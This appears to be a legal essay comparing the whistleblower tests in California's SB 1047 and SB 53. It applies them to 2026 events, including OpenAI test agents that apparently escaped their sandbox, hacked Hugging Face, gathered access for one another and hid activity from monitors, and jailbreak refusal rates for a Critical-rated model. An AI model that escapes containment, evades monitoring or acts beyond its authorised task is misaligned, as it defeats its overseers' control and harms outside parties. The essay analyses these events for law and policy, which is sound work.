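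Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down a regional water system, which would cause $800 million in damage. The expected loss is $800,000. A monitoring system would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $80,000, so the monitoring is worth $720,000. Releasing the model without it creates an unreasonable risk if the monitoring costs $200,000, but is reasonable if it costs $5 million.

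The formula could have allowed developers to tolerate more danger from more profitable models. The burden of a precaution includes the cost of delay, and a popular model might earn $100 million in two weeks. Its developer could then have claimed that a two-week delay for more testing was unjustified unless it prevented at least $100 million in expected harm. An employee could have answered that a court should count only part of that revenue, because sales that go to a rival during the delay are a loss to the company but not to society.

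A model's usefulness may also affect whether its risk is unreasonable. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. Under that test, a developer whose model speeds up cancer research would have had a better defense than one whose equally dangerous model writes advertisements.

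Whether costs count in judging "unreasonable risk" depends on the statute. The federal Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 used the phrase for chemicals, and in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of a ban on asbestos, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not weighed the costs properly. In 2016 Congress kept the phrase but told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. An employee could have argued that costs should be ignored under SB 1047 too, since its purpose was also to protect the public from rare disasters. The developer would probably have won this argument, because the bill had no instruction to ignore costs and repeatedly used "reasonable care", a negligence term.

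SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and described them as "relevant but not conclusive". They included how well the developer had followed its own safety protocol and how that protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. An employee would therefore have had useful evidence if their company was less careful than its competitors, but would not have lost merely because every company was equally careless. Hand had held in a 1932 case that a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care. Tugs without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm, and it did not matter that most other tugs had no working radios either.

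A jury would probably not have calculated anything, since California jurors decide negligence cases by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the lawyers would have argued about the same factors, and an employee often knows only some of them. A safety researcher may know how often a model helps with a weapon but not what a delay would cost. The reasonable cause standard would have reduced this problem. If a court had followed the federal rule on readily ascertainable facts, it would have judged the researcher on what she could easily have found out, and a company that kept its revenue forecasts secret could not have faulted her for ignoring them.

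### Where each test is easier to meet

SB 53's "specific and substantial danger" does not refer to costs or benefits. A danger is no less specific or substantial because removing it would cost $1 billion rather than an afternoon of an engineer's time. Whether this helps the employee depends mainly on how much the remedy would cost.

Suppose a researcher finds that her company's model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent. Few people would try to use it, and she estimates a 1 in 20,000 chance of an attack in the next year that would kill 400 people. That is 0.02 expected deaths, or an expected loss of $200,000 if preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is less than some US regulators assume. A filter that would remove almost all the risk costs $10,000. Leaving it out is clearly unreasonable, so SB 1047 would have protected her report.

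She would have a much harder time under SB 53. If a court required the harm to be likely and near, as the federal cases suggest, she would lose. If the court required only that she explain the danger, she would still have to show that a 1 in 20,000 chance is "material", and the filter's low cost would not help her.

The "unreasonable risk" test is also better for employees who report that a model's dangers are unknown. Suppose a company cancels a two-day test of its new model's biological weapons capabilities to meet a launch date, although the previous model came close to the level that the company considers dangerous. An employee could sensibly call the release an unreasonable risk, since the test would have taken only two days and the possible harm is enormous. But the employee could hardly describe a *specific* danger, because the test that might have revealed one never took place. Under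 SB 53, the employee would do better to argue that the company broke its own framework, if the framework promised the test.

SB 53's test is easier to meet than SB 1047's when the remedy would sacrifice large benefits. Suppose hospitals use a model to catch harmful drug combinations, which prevents about 2,000 serious injuries a year. The same model can guide people through making a toxic gas, and the company's filters do not stop determined users. An employee has good evidence of an even chance that someone will release the gas in a train station within a year and seriously injure 60 people. Only withdrawing the model would prevent this.

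The employee can report the danger under SB 53 because it is clearly specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, the company would have argued that the risk was reasonable because withdrawing the model would prevent about 30 expected injuries and cause about 2,000. The employee would have needed to suggest a better precaution, such as offering the model only to hospitals, and show that it was practical.

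I think SB 53 handles this case better. The company may be right to keep the model available, but the Attorney General should still be able to hear about the gas. A report does not force the company to do anything, and officials or other experts may find a precaution that the company overlooked. Regulators can reasonably weigh a risk against the benefits when deciding whether to act, but that is a poor way to decide whether a company may fire the person who raised the risk.

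The word "unreasonable" would also have led to more arguments about ordinary business judgment. Section 1102.5 does not protect mere disagreements over discretionary decisions, and how much to spend on safety is often such a decision. Under SB 53, an employee's report does not have to address cost.

### The harms each law counts

Both laws exclude small harms and list particular ways in which a model can cause a large one.

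| | SB 1047: critical harm | SB 53: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million of damage, adjusted for inflation from 2026 | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Creation or use of a weapon, resulting in mass casualties | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon, with either threshold |
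| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Attacks on any target, by a model with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with "limited" human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with "no meaningful" human oversight |
| Loss of control | Not listed separately | Evading the control of the developer or user |
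| Other causes | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None |
| Number of incidents | No limit | A single incident |

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". The term's ordinary meaning includes injuries and probably covers far fewer than 50 people, so an employee who feared that a toxic gas would kill 49 people in a remote building could have reported it. Without a number, though, borderline cases would have been uncertain. For example, a company could have argued that six deaths are not mass casualties, particularly when the alternative threshold was $500 million.

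The difference on cyberattacks is probably the most important in practice. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53 for leaving out attacks that a human directs. SB 1047 covered a model that provided "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure, so a hacker who approved every step could still have caused critical harm. SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as only those systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state". An attack on a hospital network in Ohio might not have qualified, although it could have counted under another category of critical harm.

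SB 1047 would have covered crimes a model committed with "limited" human oversight, while SB 53 requires "no meaningful" oversight. The difference matters when a person is partly involved. Suppose a criminal reads and approves a model's plan each morning, then leaves the model to steal from companies for the rest of the day. The criminal's oversight is limited, so SB 1047 would have covered the thefts, but under SB 53 the developer could argue that a daily review is meaningful. SB 1047 also included many more crimes. If a model working on its own hired people online to start wildfires, it would have been soliciting arson, which SB 53 does not list. An employee reporting the danger might still be able to argue that the fires were murder or assault if enough people were at risk.

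The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted SB 53 to include a general category for any sufficiently large harm. SB 1047 already had one, which covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to the listed harms. That category would have greatly helped an employee who discovered that a model would probably mismanage a power grid and leave 200 people to freeze. The employee would have had a better argument than the developer, because the bill required the harm to be comparable in severity but did not require a comparable cause. The developer would have argued that general words at the end of a list usually cover only things similar to those before them, and that an honest mistake is unlike a nerve agent or a crime.

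SB 53 is broader in a few respects. For example, a radioactive device might injure few people but contaminate a business district that would cost $20 billion to clean up. This can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the contamination also endangers public health. SB 1047 required mass casualties for weapons, so an employee reporting this risk would have had to rely on the bill's general category of harm. The company would then have argued that the Legislature set a dollar threshold for cyberattacks and crimes but deliberately left one out for weapons.

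SB 1047 and SB 53 also treat public information differently. Both exclude harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but SB 1047 would have let a smaller AI model count as the other source. If a free model below the threshold already gave the same advice about a pathogen, a developer could have claimed that its own model's advice did not count. SB 53 does not allow this defense, because the other source cannot be a foundation model. However, SB 1047 required the information to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person", which would have made it harder for a company to rely on an obscure technical journal.

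SB 1047's $500 million threshold referred simply to "damage" and did not exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares. An employee could therefore have counted a factory's lost sales more easily than under SB 53, and might have tried to count a fall in the share price too.

### From critical risk to catastrophic risk

Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 were that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it was not based on enough evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced long passages of his veto message, and they do not mention whistleblowers. The expert group he then convened reported in June 2025 that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law. Because releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might not be illegal, the group suggested that policymakers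 consider protecting a broader range of reports.

Wiener had dropped "unreasonable risk" by March 27, 2025. The version of SB 53 with that date, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described, instead protected reports of a "critical risk", with thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. The harm could come from a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime committed with "limited human intervention", or a model evading control. The test no longer considered the company's precautions or their cost.

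The July 8 version changed the name to "catastrophic risk" and kept the threshold of 100 people. It still covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so human-directed hacking counted. It also allowed the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". An employee who feared that a model would attack 30 hospitals in a week would not have had to argue that the attacks were one incident, because they would have been one course of conduct.

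The September 5 version reduced the number of people to 50 but removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and limited cyberattacks to those without meaningful human oversight. It also added the words "specific and substantial danger". In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, the chair says the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including by "narrowing and refining various definitions". That probably explains the new limits on cyberattacks and incidents. The committee gave no reason for the danger wording or for lowering the number of people, which made the bill broader. Wiener may have lowered the number to make up for some of the other changes, but this is a guess.

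The committee's September summary of SB 1047 also mentioned employees' right to report "noncompliance" but not their separate right to report risk, so it gives no sign that members compared "unreasonable risk" with "specific and substantial danger" and preferred one.

A developer might still argue that the Legislature approved a broad whistleblower clause in 2024 and narrower wording in 2025, so a court should not restore by interpretation what lawmakers removed. This argument is strong for SB 1047's general category of harms and its coverage of human-directed cyberattacks, which SB 53's list plainly leaves out. It is much weaker for the meaning of "specific and substantial", because that phrase did not replace "unreasonable". The two appeared in different bills, and three versions of SB 53 used neither phrase or only one of them.

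An employee can also use this history. If a developer claims that a danger is not "substantial" because the model is very useful or a safeguard would be too expensive, the employee can answer that the Legislature wrote a test allowing that defense in SB 1047 and did not use it in SB 53. The employee's argument should succeed even without the history, because SB 53's danger trigger does not mention costs or benefits.

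### Which test protects more reports

SB 1047 would probably have protected more reports than SB 53 does, mainly because it covered more kinds of harm and more groups of people. The difference is largest for contractors, employees outside the safety team, and anyone worried about human-directed cyberattacks or catastrophic accidents.

If the harm and the employee qualify under both laws, it is much less clear which test protects employees more. "Unreasonable risk" is better for employees who report unlikely disasters that a company could cheaply prevent. Such cases may be common, since many safety failures come from skipping an inexpensive test or filter. "Specific and substantial danger" is better for employees when the model is very valuable and no affordable safeguard would work. The answer also depends on how strictly California courts read "specific". If they require likely and imminent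 harm, SB 53 would exclude most warnings about rare catastrophes, and SB 1047's test would be clearly broader. If they require only an identified danger, SB 53 would protect many of the same reports without making employees defend their view of how much a company should give up for safety.

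## The two tests applied to events of 2026

This section applies the danger trigger, the violation trigger and SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" test to four events of 2026. No court has ruled on any of the events, and there are no known reports that a company punished anyone for raising them, so the answers are predictions. Each prediction assumes that a covered employee sincerely believes there is a danger, writes to the Attorney General and is then fired.

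### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models left the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which described an investigation by the research institute METR. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

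Most of the danger trigger's requirements are easy to meet. Testing a model is part of developing it, and the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. OpenAI itself wrote that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company could still argue that its staff had some oversight because they had told the models to practice hacking, but the staff had assigned test exercises. OpenAI could hardly call another break-in unforeseeable. By November, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others was describing once-hypothetical AI risks as "serious, documented concerns".

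The main difficulty is the size of the possible harm. The loss of limited private data falls far below $1 billion, and there are no reports of injuries, so the employee would have to explain what the same agents might have done next. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. If they broke into companies only to find test answers, they would have been unlikely to go on to attack a target such as a hospital.

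The employee's best reply comes from OpenAI's later investigation, which found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access for the group, and that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by others. One harmful goal could therefore have spread among hundreds of agents, which is a plausible route to a much larger harm. The employee would still need to say what the agents could have damaged and roughly what it would have cost.

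The employee would have much less trouble showing that the danger was specific. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. An employee who knew this could name the model, the reduced safeguards and the kind of task that made the agents go out of bounds. Etzel's warning about lead poisoning included no comparable details.

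#### Why the date of the report matters

OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the May activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs. An employee who wrote to the Attorney General in May would have had evidence that models were evading control, but probably none that they would attack another company, let alone cause $1 billion in damage. The July break-in came too late to give that employee reasonable cause in May. The anonymous internal channel, which requires only good faith, would have suited the employee better.

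A letter sent on July 20 would have been much stronger. Agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company was still investigating how far they had gone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the hacking of "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure" as a possible route to catastrophe. That passage concerns models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not placed the research model at that level, but an employee could reasonably cite it to explain why such access is dangerous. A court that applied only a mild filter would probably protect this report. Under a strict filter, the result would be doubtful because the harm was near in time but not likely.

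By late August, the same letter would have been weaker again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and under SB 53 the developer's activities must "pose" a danger now. The employee would need to show that the danger had continued after that model was shut down. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the break-in, went after decoy targets in 56 percent of later tests when it ran without production safeguards. If the employee knew that a team was still giving Sol unsolvable tasks without the new controls, the report would probably qualify.

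#### Whether OpenAI broke the act

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. There are no reports of injuries, so his view fits Chapter 25.1 unless the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its monitoring. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for tests designed to elicit the behavior would probably not cover any deception by the agents. But an agent that uses a forbidden channel disobeys its developer without necessarily deceiving it. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its full account, and an employee who had seen logs of agents hiding their activity from monitors could reasonably have disagreed with him.

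OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company identifies as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, gives the employee another argument. It commits OpenAI to triage, investigate and escalate potential safety incidents "as appropriate" under an internal response plan. If that commitment was in force in May, and the plan required the team to escalate what it had seen, OpenAI may have violated its framework. The employee's case would depend on the plan's wording, which is not public.

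SB 1047 would have made this much easier to report. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a covered model acted on its own. If the research model was large and expensive enough to be covered, an employee could have argued in June that OpenAI had already missed that deadline.

The employee would also have had a good argument that the risk was unreasonable. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the break-in. It left them off to measure the models' full ability, which is a legitimate reason. But monitoring that stopped attacks on outside companies would not necessarily have spoiled the measurement. The employee would still have had to show a risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparable,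 so the size of the harm would have remained a problem, though a smaller one.

### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model does so if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI also stated that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for the model to be released, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

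The designation is strong evidence of two parts of a catastrophic risk, the lack of human oversight and the scale of harm. An ability to attack "without human intervention" closely matches SB 53's requirement that there be no meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far above SB 53's thresholds. The company's SB 53 framework describes its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, and it lists a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident among the risks OpenAI assesses. OpenAI would therefore have trouble arguing that Astra's abilities are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

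But a model's ability to cause harm is different from the risk that it will. OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm in two ways, through use by a malicious person or by acting without authorization. The evidence on unauthorized action is reassuring, because Astra made no attempts on the decoy targets that had attracted Sol. On malicious use, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. OpenAI has further protections for requests that get past the refusals, including separate classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

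The remaining risk could be material even if OpenAI is right that it is acceptable. Suppose the safeguards leave a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 4,000 people. OpenAI might reasonably accept that risk because Astra also helps defenders find and fix flaws. But the risk amounts to 2 expected deaths a year, and a court that borrowed the securities-law approach could call it material. An employee can therefore agree with OpenAI's judgment about the release and still have something to report under SB 53.

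A letter that only repeated the designation might satisfy a mild filter, because it would name the model, the ability and the planned release. But it would be weak, because the employee knows about the safeguards and has to explain why the danger remains despite them. If testers had found a reliable way to get Astra to attack a power company from a single instruction, and managers had decided to release the model before fixing it, the danger trigger would probably protect an employee who reported this. If the same method worked only for a skilled hacker who directed every step, the employee would run into SB 53's gap for attacks that humans control.

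#### The promise to halt development

Whether the violation trigger is met depends on which OpenAI document counts. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt work on a Critical model until safeguard standards were in place. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some Astra training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 7 it paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before the designation. An employee could argue that OpenAI never fully halted development.

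OpenAI would probably answer that the promise takes effect when a model reaches Critical, not when the company cannot rule that out, and that it had specified the standards by September 1. The first argument is weakened by OpenAI's statement that it has, out of caution, treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The second could be decisive if internal records show when OpenAI adopted the standards.

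OpenAI could also say that the promise to halt is not legally binding because it comes from the Preparedness Framework, not the Frontier Governance Framework. The company describes the two documents as "together" explaining its practices, which helps the employee. But it also reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond what the law requires. No court has ruled on this. An employee with reasonable cause does not have to be right about it, though a company lawyer's written explanation would be hard to ignore.

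A missing document would be a much simpler violation to look for. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. If managers released Astra without that document, a covered employee could report the omission without discussing hacking.

SB 1047 would have helped an employee in one way, because it covered attacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave a human precise instructions. But OpenAI's delays, limits on access and new monitoring would have been evidence that any remaining risk was reasonable. On the published facts, the employee would have had trouble naming a precaution OpenAI had not taken that was clearly worth its cost. The unfixed flaw in the power company example would have changed that conclusion too.

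### Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The second conclusion does less to rule out a catastrophic risk under SB 53 than it seems to, because the law does not require a weapon to be novel. A well-funded group that released a known nerve agent in a stadium could easily kill more than 50 people. If a model had given expert-level help with the release, the attack would fall within the definition of catastrophic risk even though the weapon was decades old. A developer's own threshold therefore does not settle whether a risk meets the legal definition.

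The first conclusion raises a question about the meaning of "expert-level assistance". One reading is help that lifts a novice to an expert's level. That reading usually favors employees, but here it favors the developer, because a well-resourced group may already employ experts. The other reading is help as good as an expert's, which favors the employee because experts can receive it too. The definition does not limit who must receive the help, so the employee has the better argument, as long as the model materially contributes to an attack that the group could not have carried out as easily alone.

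The system card's warning is also about a model without safeguards. If Anthropic's safeguards work well, its service may add little to what those attackers can do, and an employee who only copied the warning into a letter would probably not show a material risk. The most useful additional evidence would be that the model's weights are poorly protected. Well-resourced attackers are the most likely to be able to steal weights, and a thief can run the model without the company's filters. SB 53 covers risks from storing a model, so a security engineer who found that an outsider could copy Mythos 5's weights could report that and use the system card to establish what a thief could do with them.

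The system card is not itself evidence of a violation, because Chapter 25.1 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. An employee would need to know that the company had left out or misdescribed something important. For example, if the written criteria set the weapons threshold at 60 percent on a test and the model scored 72 percent, the published conclusion could be materially misleading. If the criteria called only for expert judgment and the experts split four to three, the company's statement was probably reasonable and made in good faith.

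Under SB 1047, the employee would have had to compare the danger with the cost of reducing it. Anthropic might have shown that protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service is extremely expensive. But if the engineer had found an unprotected copy on a forgotten server, deleting it would have cost almost nothing, so leaving it there would have been an unreasonable risk.

### How much a developer's own findings count

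The Astra designation and the Anthropic system card both help employees more than a colleague's opinion would. A developer usually knows more about its models than anyone else and has commercial reasons to conclude that they are safe, so a disinterested observer could reasonably believe a developer that concludes its model is dangerous. The employee does not have to show that the finding was correct.

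A high risk rating is weaker evidence if the developer assigned it only as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it was, and on August 7 it knew only that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. By September 1 it had tests in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. An employee who wrote in September could therefore rely on much better evidence than one who wrote in early August. Courts should not treat every cautious rating as an admission, because that would give developers a reason to stop being cautious.

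OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a "major warning shot". Their agreement supports an employee's belief that the danger was real. But the phrase includes no probability or death toll, so the employee still has to connect the incident to SB 53's thresholds.

The employee also has to consider findings of low risk, and a good study can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an alarming test result is genuine, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is 6 percent. The company then runs another study, which would miss a genuine danger 30 percent of the time and correctly find no danger 90 percent of the time when there was none. If the study finds no danger, the chance that the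 original result is genuine falls to about 33 percent, and the overall risk to about 3.3 percent. That could still be material. If the study would miss a genuine danger only 1 percent of the time, the same finding would reduce the overall risk to less than 0.2 percent, and the researcher's belief would be much harder to defend.

Employees often know how good a study was because they may have worked on it. OpenAI treats one-time tests of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it might do in real use, since better tools and techniques can reveal more. An employee could cite this position to dispute a claim that one reassuring test settled the matter. A reassuring result should count for more if the company tested the same model under realistic conditions and shared its reasoning with the employee, and for less if it published only a conclusion.

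A developer's finding that risk is low should never automatically defeat an employee's claim. SB 53 lets employees report that a developer has made a false statement about catastrophic risk, and that right would be nearly useless if the developer could defend itself by citing the statement. A jury should consider both the finding and the employee's reasons for doubting it, unless no reasonable person could share those doubts.

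### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and explained why on X. In a post reproduced in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, he wrote that he had spent three years doing pretraining research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that neither company was acting responsibly. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity within this decade. Neither Huamani nor Axios mentions any retaliation against him.

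Section 1107.1 does not protect the posts, because the public is not a listed recipient. Even a detailed post about a model that was about to cause a disaster would be unprotected. Sending a copy of the letter to the Attorney General could have made the letter a protected disclosure, but would not have protected the posts. If the company fired an employee who did both, it could try to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them for the posts alone.

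A private letter to the Attorney General with the same content would have had a different problem because its warning was too general. The possible harm exceeds 50 deaths, and some of Coxon's colleagues considered the risk far from negligible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Under the automatic reading, in which any catastrophic risk meets the danger test, such a letter would have a fair chance of protection.

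Even a mild filter would probably exclude it, because the posts as reported do not identify a model, a failed test or a decision that would lead to the deaths. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Coxon as arguing that safety work cannot withstand competitive pressure and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. That may be right, and it may matter more than any single test result, but it resembles Etzel's criticism of the government's lead policy. Hubinger's support was also limited, since he considered the risk from present models low and worried about superintelligence that might emerge from AI systems improving themselves, as NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* reported. A developer would argue that its activities do not yet "pose" that danger.

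Coxon might also not have been a covered employee. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and a researcher who improves it is not obviously responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger's job fits that definition much more easily. An alignment researcher who sent the Attorney General a similar warning would therefore be more likely to be covered, but the warning would still need to be specific.

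Coxon comes closer to describing a violation when he writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. Chapter 25.1 prohibits a developer from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A cautious tone is not a false statement, and Coxon does not identify a specific false statement in the quoted posts. But a covered employee would have a strong claim under the violation trigger if they gave the Attorney General an email in which an executive called a model's risk serious, along with the company's public statement the next day that the risk was negligible.

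SB 1047 would not have protected the posts either, since its whistleblower clause covered only reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The bill would have made a private letter easier to protect, because the clause covered all of a developer's employees, including pretraining researchers. The letter would still have had to concern an AI model that "poses" an unreasonable risk, and that wording is hard to apply to a race among companies to build future models.

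A few added details could make the general warning a protected one. Suppose a safety researcher told the Attorney General that her company would start training a model next month to improve its own successors, that the company's monitoring had missed 7 of the previous model's 20 escape attempts, and that managers had refused to delay the training. She could also explain how such a model could attack hospitals or power stations if it escaped. She could add that she fears human extinction, as Coxon does, but her protection would not depend on it.

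### Results for the four events

The first three rows cover hypothetical cases in which a covered employee sends the Attorney General only the published facts. The last two rows treat Coxon's choice of audience separately from the content of his warning.

| Report | Danger trigger | Violation trigger | SB 1047 | Fact that would most help the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Probably protected on July 20 under a mild filter; doubtful in May or late August | Doubtful | Easier than SB 53, though the size of the harm is still disputed | Agents had a route to a system whose failure would cost over $1 billion |
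| Astra's Critical designation | Arguable | Arguable if the promise to halt development is binding | Doubtful | OpenAI knew of a reliable way around the safeguards and left it open |
| System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Doubtful | Probably not protected | Doubtful | Outsiders could copy the model's weights |
| Coxon's posts on X | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | None, because the public is not a listed recipient |
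| The same warning in a letter to the Attorney General | Probably not protected, except under the automatic reading | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | A named model with a failed safeguard, or a specific false statement by the company |
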